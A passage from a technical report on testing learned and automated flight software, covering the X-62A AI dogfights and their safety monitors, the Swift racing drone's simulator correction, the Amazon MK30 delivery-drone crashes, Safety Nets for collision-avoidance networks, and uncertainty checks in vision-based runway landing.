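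In September 2023 the X-62A moved on to a real opponent, an F-16 with a human pilot. The flights progressed from defensive manoeuvres to attacking ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes, according to the school's deputy commandant in a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024). The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

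Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine, however, reports 21 flights before the dogfights, so the total may be higher. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the agents daily and updated the flight control software overnight for use the next morning.

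No civil authority would let a company change an airliner's software at that pace. The Air Force could make changes that quickly because it had several layers of protection against an accident caused by the agent.

| Protection | What it did |
|---|---|
| Software checks before flight | Tested the agents against safety and training rules |
| Limits on the engagement | Required at least 10,000 feet of altitude and 1,000 feet of separation from other aircraft |
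| Safety trips | Monitored more than 200 limits and took control from the agent when the jet approached one |
| Safety pilots on board | Could switch off the agent at any time |

The safety trips are a form of runtime assurance. When one is triggered, it disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The Air Current, an aviation publication, reports that the Air Force proved this system in the late 1990s. Calspan, a contractor on the programme, confirms that the engineers who upgraded the jet for agents did not change it. The system had therefore been in use for more than two decades, and its designers had never seen the agents. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that all these tests counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

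The safety pilots never had to switch off an agent during the dogfights, and DARPA's programme manager said the same of the earlier flights. But 21 flights without a takeover show only that the true takeover rate is below about one flight in seven, at 95% confidence. The agents and control software changed constantly, so the flights did not all test the same system. Pilot takeovers also differ from safety trips, which the jet triggers by itself. The campaign is much stronger evidence that unproven software can be tested safely this way than that any one agent is safe.

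Shield AI gives the clearest example of a problem that simulation missed. Its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, a tactic that had worked and been rewarded in the simulator, but a pilot in the cockpit noticed that the approach was unstable. Pilots recommended a rule linking closing speed to distance. Engineers built the rule into the training, and later flights were more precise and safer.

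### A monitor that worked with a simplified model

The old safety trips take control away completely. In September 2024 the X-62A tested a gentler monitor called Guardrails, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe. The monitor repeatedly predicts what would happen if the jet began an escape manoeuvre at that moment, namely a level 180-degree turn. The smallest safety margin along the predicted path is h. The monitor then mixes the pilot's command with the escape command:

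command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × escape, where λ = e^(−βh).

Far from any limit, λ is almost 0 and the pilot has almost full control. At the limit, h is 0, λ is 1 and the escape manoeuvre takes over. The constant β sets how early the monitor starts to act. For example, if β is set so that the pilot has half of the control at a margin of 5 seconds, the pilot has 75% at 10 seconds.

The team flew 14 test points in five flights, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside a virtual fence. However, the force on the aircraft briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The monitor had capped the command correctly, but the control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than they did in the monitor's model. The jet also bounced gently near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth.

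Guardrails is mathematically guaranteed to keep the modelled aircraft within its limits. The model treats the jet as a single point and leaves out wind, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to the real F-16. Singletary and colleagues suggest a wider margin or a better model of the control surfaces, both of which require measuring the overshoot in flight. The tests also used a human pilot, so they do not show how well Guardrails restrains a learned agent, which might approach a limit in ways a person would not.

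### Later flights, from missile evasion to live sensors

In 2025 students at the school worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train agents to evade missiles. The engineers used domain randomisation, varying the simulator's physics during training so that the agent had to cope with every version. They hoped the real physics would fall within that range. According to Aerospace America, the best of dozens of agents moved from simple to detailed simulators. At least five then flew on the X-62A, in about six flights against simulated missiles.

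The crew expected most of the manoeuvres, but in one case an agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose down, lifting them out of their seats. This would have been harmless on a drone without passengers, but it surprised pilots who had already watched the agents in a simulator. Participants concluded that the training method had transferred to real flight. They did not measure success by the number of escapes, because their aim was to test the method and some of the simulated missiles were impossible to evade. Engineers also used lessons from the flights to update the software and tested the updates within hours, according to The Aviationist (2026).

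These flights still simulated much of a real mission. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the X-62A had not yet combined agents with real sensors or faced uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, the Air Force tested agents with a real sensor in one of two concurrent test programmes, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The agents used the sensor, an infrared one mounted under the jet, to find and approach other aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a T-38 training jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026).

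Clouds and warm backgrounds can cause errors in an infrared sensor that don't arise with a simulated target, so these flights test perception as well as control. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had also flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with an add-on kit, with a pilot aboard who could switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use several such jets to test groups of agents together.

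### Swift: correcting the simulator with 50 seconds of flight

Swift's developers published far more detail than the Air Force, including how they measured and corrected the simulator's errors. The 870-gram drone raced on an indoor track with seven square gates and a 75-metre lap. It carries a camera, a motion sensor and a computer. One part of the software estimates the drone's position and detects the gates. A small neural network, the control policy, then sets the total thrust and the rate of rotation, the same commands that human racers give.

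In training, the policy earned reward for moving towards the next gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly, and it lost reward for crashing. The researchers then corrected the simulator in four steps:

1. They flew the first version of the policy on the real track for three runs, about 50 seconds in all. External motion-capture cameras supplied the drone's exact position, so the policy did not yet depend on its own sensors.
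2. They compared the position, speed and orientation that Swift's own sensors estimated with the motion-capture values. The errors varied randomly, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that produces new errors of the same kind.
3. They compared the drone's measured acceleration with the simulator's prediction. These errors were largely repeatable. For any moment in the simulation, the researchers looked up the five most similar moments among 800 to 1,000 recorded ones and added the average error.
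4. They trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, using a fifth as many steps as before, and flew it on the track with its own sensors only.

To test the value of this correction, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with a policy trained in an idealised simulator, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a system that followed a precomputed, theoretically fastest path.

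| Simulated conditions | Swift (with correction) | Idealised training | Randomised training | Precomputed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple physics, perfect sensing | Finished | Finished | Finished | Finished, with the fastest lap |
| Simple physics, noisy sensing | Finished | No complete lap | No complete lap | No complete lap |
| Realistic physics, perfect sensing | Finished | No complete lap | No complete lap | No complete lap |
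| Realistic physics, noisy sensing | Finished | No complete lap | No complete lap | No complete lap |

The best performer under ideal conditions could not finish a lap under realistic ones, so a ranking from an idealised simulator can be badly misleading. But the comparison favours Swift, because the noise in the test came from the same model of sensing errors that Swift had trained with. The researchers therefore gave the alternatives that model too, in a further test with simple physics. All three did better, but only Swift reliably finished the track. A second round of correction changed lap times by about 0.02 seconds, which suggests that 50 seconds of data captured most of what mattered on this track.

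Randomised training failed here but worked for Have Remy, probably because Have Remy's task left more room for error. A racing drone at the limit of its motors has to pass through a gate, while a jet dodging a simulated missile thousands of feet up can be well off its expected path without consequences. The accuracy a simulator needs therefore depends on the task as well as the aircraft.

### What the races showed

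The real races independently tested the corrected simulator. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions, each of whom had practised on the track for a week, and its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two because it was slower. Collisions therefore accounted for losses in 8 of 25 races, or 32%. Part of the reason is that its racing reward led it to fly as fast as it could even when it was well ahead, and it could not sense the other drone. Even so, the results show that software can be better than the best human pilots at one task and still be far too unreliable to fly over people.

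The correction also applied only to one drone, one track and one set of sensors. Kaufmann and colleagues say that the errors depend on all three, and that the perception system can fail if the track looks different than it did in training, for example because the light has changed. Human racers adapt easily to such changes and can keep flying after a crash, which Swift was not trained to do. In a commentary quoted in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, the researcher Guido de Croon named wind, less clearly defined gates and other drones as further unsolved difficulties. A delivery drone would meet most of these difficulties in ordinary use.

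Other teams have since moved closer to ordinary conditions. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a system that used a single camera to win an autonomous racing contest run by outside organisers in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Swift had used a more expensive stereo camera on a track where its developers could collect motion-capture data.

*SkyDreamer* (2025) replaces the separate perception and control parts with one network that turns camera images directly into commands. The researchers trained it in simulation and flew it on the type of drone used in Abu Dhabi. In three of the four earlier systems of this kind that they compared it with, the drone really flew, but the network saw computer-generated images based on the drone's motion-capture position. Such flights test how well the simulator modelled the aerodynamics, but not whether the network can interpret a real camera's images.

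### What regulators ask before they credit simulation

Authorities have accepted simulators for pilot training for decades. Part 60 of the US aviation regulations requires a training simulator's test results to match data from the real aircraft within set tolerances.

The evidence the FAA requires to approve an aircraft or a safety function depends on what the simulation would replace. The agency required real flights for the M2's reliability record, but it accepts simulated encounters as evidence for traffic services that help drones avoid crewed aircraft.

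On these precedents, a company that wanted credit for simulated tests of a learned controller would have to provide at least the following:

- A comparison with flights that it did not use to tune the simulator. Swift's 50 seconds of data could not serve as both the correction and the proof that the correction worked.
- Evidence that the remaining error is small compared with the safety margin. Suppose that a drone stays at least 10 metres inside its boundary in a million simulated flights. If real flights show that it drifts up to 4 metres further than the simulator predicts, 6 metres remain. If they show 12 metres, the million simulated flights prove nothing about containment.
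- A reason to believe that the simulated winds, obstacles and faults occur about as often as they do where the drone will fly.
- A record showing that the simulated software is the version on the aircraft.

Retraining a learned controller makes it harder to validate the simulator. Recorded flights validate a simulator only for the speeds, angles and manoeuvres flown, and a retrained controller may fly differently, as the crew of the Have Remy flight found when they floated out of their seats. The developer then has to show that the new version stays within the range already checked, or fly it again. The X-62A team could fly a new version every morning because two pilots were ready to take over and more than 200 automatic limits were in place. A delivery drone has no pilot on board and usually far fewer such limits.

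## Crashes after approval: Amazon's MK30 delivery drone

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone shows what can happen when new software fails with no pilot ready to take over. On 16 December 2024, after a software update, two MK30s shut off their motors in mid-air at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Since then, other MK30s have hit a crane, two cables and an apartment building on delivery flights.

### What the FAA had approved

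The MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers and cruises on its wings at up to 73 mph. It weighs up to 83.2 pounds, including a 5-pound parcel, which it drops from about 13 feet while hovering. At that weight and speed, its kinetic energy is about 15,000 foot-pounds, below the maximum allowed for the durability and reliability testing that Matternet's M2 went through to get its type certificate. The MK30 has no type certificate. Amazon flies it under a Section 44807 exemption from airworthiness certification, a Part 135 air carrier certificate, and operations specifications that the FAA amends for each new drone model or delivery area.

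Amazon obtained its air carrier certificate in 2020. UAS Vision's *FAA Issues Part 135 Air Carrier Certificate to Amazon Prime Air* explains that an exemption let an earlier drone, the MK27, deliver goods while Amazon worked towards certification. The MK30 followed the same path. In November 2024, just after receiving permission to fly the MK30 beyond visual line of sight, Amazon began using it for deliveries from Tolleson, a suburb of Phoenix. The FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024) allowed for up to 469 flights a day there.

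Before granting such an exemption, the FAA has to consider the drone's size, weight, speed and capabilities, and where it will fly. The listed factors do not include a failure rate. According to *Appendix F. Public Comments*, the FAA found that Amazon's drones and operations create no hazard to the public or to other airspace users, and it attached conditions to limit the risk.

Amazon reported 5,166 test flights by early 2025, totalling 908 hours. Its engineers used software to stop a motor or propeller in flight and checked that the drone could still return and land. They also disabled the main flight computer to see whether the backup took over. In other tests, they flew aeroplanes and helicopters towards the drone. They looked for single points of failure, such as one power source feeding both a component and its backup.

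In a September 2024 test, according to Drone News Africa's *Amazon suspends delivery trials after drones crash* (2025), staff triggered a planned motor failure on one MK30, which headed for an alternate landing pad. They then launched a second MK30 by mistake, and its own planned motor failure sent it to the same pad. The two collided about 130 feet above it. Both had followed their emergency plans, but nothing in those plans stopped them from using the same pad at the same time. Amazon changed its procedures and training, and the FAA cleared the MK30 for deliveries the following month.

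### Two crashes in four minutes

On the morning of 16 December 2024, an MK30 dropped a package at a mock house on the Pendleton range and returned to land. At 217 feet it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet. These details come from Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report on documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The chain of events had five links:

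1. Amazon updated the drone's software. According to DroneDJ (2025), the change made the lidar, the drone's laser height sensor, more sensitive.
2. The lidar gave a false altitude.
3. The flight software treated the false altitude as a landing.
4. The software then switched off the motors, as it should after a real landing.
5. No independent sensor was in place to block the shutdown.

A drone takes about four seconds to fall from that height, too little time for an operator to notice the error and restart the motors.

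The NTSB has finished this investigation and found that the probable cause was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power (reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*). The role of rain is less clear. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made rain more likely to confuse the lidar. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. A weather station can miss a light local shower, so both accounts could be accurate. If the air was dry, something else triggered the false readings, and retesting the drone in rain would not prove that Amazon had removed the fault.

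### Which checks could have caught the fault

The false reading and the shutdown are separate problems, and a given check may be good at finding one but not the other.

| Check | False altitude reading | Shutdown in mid-air |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only if the simulator models how the updated lidar responds to rain or dust | Yes, if engineers feed the software a false reading of zero feet |
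| Repeating earlier flight tests | Only if the new flights meet the conditions that trigger the error | Only if the false reading occurs |
| Second sensor | Does not prevent it | Yes, unless the same conditions also mislead the second sensor |

The easiest of these checks is the simulated false reading. The engineer replaces the altitude signal during a simulated descent and watches what the motors do, which requires no model of rain. This check would have exposed the dangerous logic even before the update. Amazon's account of its testing describes motor and computer failures, but not a sensor that keeps working and gives a wrong value.

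Whether repeated flight tests reveal a weather-related fault depends on luck. If the triggering conditions occur on one day in 20, 20 days of test flights have a 36% chance of missing them (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Still, the fault did appear in testing, at a closed range where nobody was hurt. Amazon said tests there push its aircraft past their limits and that it expects such incidents. This is a weak explanation for the December crashes, because both drones were on ordinary mock deliveries. NBC News' *Amazon gets FAA approval for new delivery drone* also reports that Amazon had promoted the MK30 as able to fly in light rain.

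The MK27 also had two squat switches, metal prongs under the drone that were pushed in when it touched the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the software registered a landing only if at least two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, detected one. Under that rule, a false lidar reading in mid-air would not have registered as a landing, because neither switch would have been pushed in.

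Voting makes a mid-air shutdown much less likely if the sensors fail independently. If each one falsely indicates a landing once in 10,000 flights, relying on the lidar alone would cause a shutdown at that same rate, while two false signals would coincide about once in 33 million flights. Independence is a reasonable assumption for the lidar and the switches, because rain that causes a false lidar reading does not press a metal switch. Mud or ice could affect both switches, however.

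Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Its engineers may have considered them unnecessary because the MK30 only hovers over customers' gardens, whereas the MK27 was designed to be able to land in them. Amazon's spokesperson called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. She said that Amazon now does the switches' job by other means and that the drone combines several inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but she declined to describe them. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the new inputs are independent. Dust, for example, could mislead two optical sensors at once.

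The FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025) describes the MK30's camera and avionics as having "redundancy for critical systems". This is too general to show that the drone had a second way to detect a landing. Bloomberg found the same wording in FAA documents when it reported on the crashes.

The software should require much stronger evidence to stop the motors than to leave them running, because falsely detecting a landing makes an 80-pound drone fall out of the sky, while missing a real one leaves the propellers turning on a closed pad. A similar accident had already happened in June 2019, when strong vibration on the Aurora PAV, an experimental aircraft flying in Virginia, triggered its ground-sensing system and the autopilot slowed the rotors in flight, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

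### The pause and the restart

Amazon kept delivering to customers for a month after the crashes, then stopped on 17 January 2025 to change the software. It said service would resume once the FAA approved the changes. Amazon said the December crashes were not the main reason for the pause. It blamed dust near Phoenix, which could interfere with an altitude sensor in extremely rare cases, though it had seen no safety event from this in service. But the dust in Arizona and the false readings in Oregon affected the same measurement, which the drone used in deciding to stop its motors.

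The FAA approved the updates, including changes to altitude sensing, on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. Amazon said it had tested the changes rigorously, but it published only its total of 5,166 flights, not how many it flew on the new version.

Another MK30 crashed at Pendleton during the pause. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a test on 21 February of the "safe contingent landing", in which the drone looks for a clear place to land when something goes wrong. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The flight ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30. Because staff deliberately blocked the MK30's path, this accident fits Amazon's description of testing past the limits much better than the December crashes do.

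### The crane at Tolleson

The crashes on 1 October 2025 happened on commercial flights, about 1.25 miles from Amazon's Tolleson base. The NTSB's account, which *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reproduces, gives these times:

- 06:58: Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction.
- 07:30 to 08:00: Workers raise a mobile crane at a building site.
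- 09:49: An MK30 on its planned route, about 200 feet up, hits the boom. The crane operator stops work.
- 09:56: A second MK30 leaves the base in the same direction.
- 09:58: The second drone hits the stationary boom.

Amazon's crews scanned the area in the morning and at about midday, so a crane raised at 8:00 could stand for about four hours before the next scan. Both drones' batteries caught fire. The NTSB recorded no injuries, but Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* cites local reports that medics treated one person for smoke inhalation.

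Visibility was ten miles and the wind was calm, so a pilot looking ahead would probably have seen the crane. Amazon's planning software routes drones around known obstacles, such as buildings, bridges and power lines, but this crane was not one of them. The drone's sensors check for a clear landing spot and for other aircraft. If Amazon relied on the rooftop scans to find new obstacles along the route, the drones worked as designed and the procedure had a four-hour gap. If the sensors were also supposed to detect a crane in cruise, they failed twice in clear weather. Amazon lists construction cranes among its test equipment but doesn't explain how it used them.

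AOPA, the private pilots' association, argued in its comments on Part 108 that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first crashed, so holding all flights on a route when a drone disappears would have prevented the second crash, whatever had caused the first. The two collisions also count as one failure statistically, because both drones flew towards the same unmapped crane.

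Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona and said the next day that they would resume on Friday 3 October (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). Its internal review found no fault in the drone or its systems, and it added visual inspections to look for moving obstructions. More frequent inspections leave less time for new obstructions to appear unnoticed, but they cannot rule them out, since workers can raise a crane in half an hour. After the January pause, the restart had depended on FAA approval of new software. This time Amazon relied on its own review, and both federal investigations were still open when Bloomberg reported the planned restart in *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025).

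The NTSB had not published a probable cause by August 2026, when NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of the agency's records, still had only a factual report on the crash. The first drone's data put it at about 200 feet just before the crash, but the crane operator estimated that the drones hit the boom at 150 to 165 feet, and the difference is unexplained. It is also unclear whether the second drone's four-second descent from 200 to 60 feet began before or after the impact.

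### Cables and an apartment building

On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden. It made a safe contingency landing with damaged propellers, and Amazon reported the incident itself. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB decided the incident did not meet its threshold for one. In February 2026, another MK30 crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas.

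Another drone hit a cable on 20 November 2026, in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that the drone had dropped off a bottle of shampoo and was climbing when it hit the fibre-optic cable. It then struck a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines. Nobody was hurt. The FAA is investigating. The NTSB told Gil that it had not decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that both agencies are investigating. No cause has been established.

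The customer said the cable knocked off a propeller and the drone then struggled to climb. Amazon had tested flight without a propeller many times, but stopping one with a software command doesn't reproduce a cable strike, which can also damage other parts or pull the drone off balance at the same moment.

On every delivery, the drone descends to about 13 feet and climbs again, passing the height at which cables run to houses. These cables are thin, easy for a camera to miss, and may not appear on any map. The Pendleton range has a mock house, but the FAA describes the land around it as having "few to no trees". Thousands of flights there therefore provide little evidence of how often a drone will hit something above a suburban garden.

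### How many accidents for how many deliveries

The number of flights puts the accidents in context, but Amazon disclosed little about it for years. FLYING reported in November 2025 that the company had passed 100 deliveries in 2023 and had given no update since. Gil now says there are nearly 6,000 flights a day and hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026.

Two crashes in 2026, in Richardson and Huntington Woods, have drawn national attention. If Amazon had made 200,000 deliveries, the observed rate would be one crash in 100,000, and the true rate would be below about one in 32,000 at 95% confidence. With 500,000 deliveries, the observed rate would be one in 250,000 and the upper bound about one in 79,000. There may have been other crashes, since a crash in an empty field seldom makes the news.

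These figures are much better than the test flights could show. Even if the two December crashes were the only failures in 5,166 test flights, the bound would be only about one in 820. The figures also support Amazon's statement that incidents are extremely rare for any one customer. But at 6,000 flights a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means a crash about every 17 days, and one in 250,000 a crash every six weeks. At the same rates, Amazon's goal of 500 million deliveries a year by 2030 would mean 2,000 to 5,000 crashes a year, so the drone would have to become far more reliable as the service grows.

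### Flight evidence belongs to the version that flew

The MK30's software changed during Amazon's 5,166 flights, so they are not all evidence about the same aircraft. The December update introduced a fault that could make the drone switch itself off in the air, which the earlier safe landings could not have revealed.

After an update, flights on the old version are still evidence of how long the motors, wings and batteries last, but earlier tests no longer apply to any function the update can affect. These functions can be hard to identify. The December update changed how the drone measured altitude, and the dangerous result came from the logic that stops the motors after landing. Even if nobody had edited that logic, its old test results no longer applied because its input had changed. Engineers therefore have to trace each changed signal to every function that uses it. For altitude, these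 include hovering, dropping the parcel, landing, emergency landing and motor shutdown.

They can then repeat the simulated tests for all those functions, including false sensor readings, in a few hours. Flight tests take much longer. The FAA's 2025 review of the Pendleton range assumed up to 48 MK30 flights a day, five days a week. Showing at 95% confidence that a new version fails less than once in 1,000 flights takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, or more than 12 weeks at that pace. A company that updates its software every month could not finish those flights for one version before releasing the next.

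The customer fleet could make 3,000 flights in half a day, but that would mean testing new software over people's homes. As a compromise, 5% of the fleet could receive the update first. Those drones would make about 300 flights a day and reach 3,000 in ten days, while the other 95% flew the version with the longer record. The company should first complete the simulated tests and some flights at the range, and it needs a quick way to return the updated drones to the old version. A ten-day trial can still miss rare weather, so the first drones updated should include some in rainy and dusty areas.

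The FAA reviewed the MK30's altitude changes before deliveries resumed in 2025. It could do so because Amazon was a single company operating under an exemption. Under the proposed Part 108, manufacturers would declare compliance themselves, and the accepted standards would largely determine how much retesting an update needed.

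## A neural network that finds the runway: vision-based landing

A simulated false altitude reading could have exposed the fault in Amazon's MK30 because engineers knew that the motors should keep running. They can test a neural network just as directly if a reference gives the right answer for every input. The networks that compress ACAS collision-avoidance tables have such a reference, but a network that detects runways in camera images does not.

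### Networks that copy a collision-avoidance table

The raw cost tables behind ACAS X take up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026). Even a horizontal ACAS Xu table cut down about 180-fold takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and a current flight management computer may have only 512 megabytes. Neural networks trained to replace the tables need only a few megabytes, but they give the wrong advice in some situations, and nobody can identify those situations by reading the networks' weights.

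Formal verification can help by proving mathematically that software has some property for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. Many of these networks are built from units that pass on a positive input unchanged (on) and otherwise output zero (off). Once an analyst fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that a solver can check exactly. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns, which can reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for 100 units.

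A solver called Reluplex made such proofs practical for small networks, and its developers used it to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. A property might be that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. These proofs don't rule out other kinds of bad advice. Reluplex's running time also grows exponentially with network size.

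Other researchers used reachability analysis, which calculates every position the two aircraft could reach if one followed the network's advice. They proved that two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, avoid collisions under stated assumptions. But in 2022 Bak and Tran analysed a compressed early prototype of ACAS Xu together with the aircraft's motion and found it unsafe. In a later comparison of verification methods, none was both complete and fast enough for large networks.

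Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem with a design called a Safety Net:

1. Train the networks on the table.
2. Run them on every entry in the table and compare the advice.
3. Store every entry where they differ in a list of exceptions.
4. In flight, look in the list first, and use the network only if the situation is not there.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
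| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | About 2.2 million | About 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Entries stored as exceptions | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total memory | About 5 megabytes | About 234 megabytes |

The combined system matches the table at every entry, however good or bad the networks are. A worse network only makes the list longer.

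The guarantee does not cover situations between the entries. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's heading, which are 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced, so the software would treat a heading of 4 degrees as 0. The original ACAS method interpolates between neighbouring entries and may give different advice from the software. An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The 2026 design covers more situations, but with a weaker kind of proof.

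HCAS is also much simpler than ACAS Xu. It assumes that both aircraft fly at about 118 knots, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A comparable table for the full standard would have roughly 10,000 times as many entries. A Safety Net also copies any mistake in the table.

### Why images have no such table

Christensen and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same table entries. This is acceptable here because the table contains every input the networks will ever receive. Normally it would be a serious error, because a network can memorise its training examples and fail on new ones.

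Nobody can list every image a camera could produce. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that several runway networks use, contains 150,528 brightness values from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Almost all of them are noise, and no rule separates the ones that show a runway from the rest. The correct answer for each image also has to come from another source, usually a simulator or a survey that gives the runway's true position. Developers can therefore only test a sample and argue that the network will do as well on images outside it.

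### From the image to the aircraft's position

Airports guide aircraft to the runway with radio equipment, and satellite navigation can be jammed. An aircraft that could land by camera would not depend on either. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from Airbus's research unit Acubed, describes the aim as landing almost anywhere without needing navigation equipment at every airport.

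A typical system works in three steps:

1. Software finds the runway in the full image and cuts out a small window around it.
2. A neural network marks the runway's four corners in the window.
3. A conventional program calculates the position and orientation from which a camera would see the corners at those points. It needs the runway's surveyed coordinates and the properties of the lens.

The third step magnifies small errors. Suppose that a runway 50 metres wide appears 10 pixels wide from 4 kilometres away. If the network puts one corner a pixel too far out, the runway seems 11 pixels wide, and a calculation from the width alone gives a distance of

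4 km × 10/11 ≈ 3.6 km.

The error is about 360 metres. An aircraft that used the incorrect distance to choose its height on a 3-degree descent would fly about 19 metres too low. The same one-pixel error shifts the sideways position by only 5 metres. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that errors of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path.

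### Accuracy in the 2025 study

The best-documented design comes from researchers at Stanford University and Airbus. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts standard image-recognition networks to find the runway's corners. For each corner, the network produces a coarse grid of weights over the image, and the software takes the weighted average of the grid positions. If 75% of the weight falls on column 10 and 25% on column 11, the estimate is 10.25. Averaging gives a finer position than the grid itself and adds very little to the size of the network.

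The images came from LARD, a public collection of runway approaches. The team lists 10,093 training and 1,261 validation images, although it also describes an 80/20 split. It cropped every image to a window that was certain to contain the runway, so the study did not test finding the runway in the full image.

| Network | Mean error with a conventional output layer | Mean error with the weighted average |
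|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 pixels | 0.80 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 pixels | 0.65 pixels |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 pixels | 0.50 pixels |

All the models processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop, which is fast enough for an approach.

The validation images were selected at random, so the network may have trained on other pictures of the same runways. In a harder test in 2026, Valentin and colleagues trained a different type of network on LARD 2.0, a larger collection whose training and test images come from different airports. The median error was 1.3 pixels on the training images and 1.9 on the test images. The mean test error was 4.4 pixels because the network made large errors on a minority of images, many with hidden or cut-off runways. The networks differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of new airports, but it does show that an average error below one pixel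 on familiar data is a poor guide to the worst errors on new data.

### How well the network estimates its own error

The 2025 network also outputs an uncertainty for each corner coordinate, as a standard deviation in pixels. Training penalized errors that were large compared with this uncertainty, and also uncertainties that were larger than necessary. The uncertainty should therefore be small for a sharp, close runway and large for a distant or blurred one.

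Such estimates are calibrated if they match the actual errors. When the network gives an uncertainty of 1 pixel, about 68% of its errors should be smaller than 1 pixel and about 95% smaller than 2 pixels. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident. Increasing every uncertainty by about 20% would have corrected the overconfidence on the validation images.

A 20% error in the stated uncertainty matters little for typical images. If the true uncertainty is 1.2 pixels and the network gives 1, about 60% of errors fall within 1 pixel instead of 68%. But if the errors follow a bell curve, those larger than five times the stated uncertainty would be about 50 times as common as the network's figures imply. Safety calculations depend on these rare, large errors. The validation set has about 10,000 corner coordinates, too few to check whether a one-in-a-million error is really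 that rare.

### The check that rejects bad positions

A network can be confident and wrong, so Valentin and colleagues added a runtime monitor borrowed from satellite navigation. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can compare their signals and raise an alarm if they disagree, a method known as receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Runway corners allow a similar comparison. Four corners give eight measurements, two for each corner, while the aircraft's position and orientation involve only six unknowns. The two spare measurements make the check possible:

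1. Find the position and orientation that best fit the corners, with less weight on the uncertain ones.
2. Calculate where a camera there would see each corner.
3. Divide each difference from the network's estimate by the stated uncertainty, square the results and add them up, with an adjustment for the fitting.
4. Reject the position if the total is too large.

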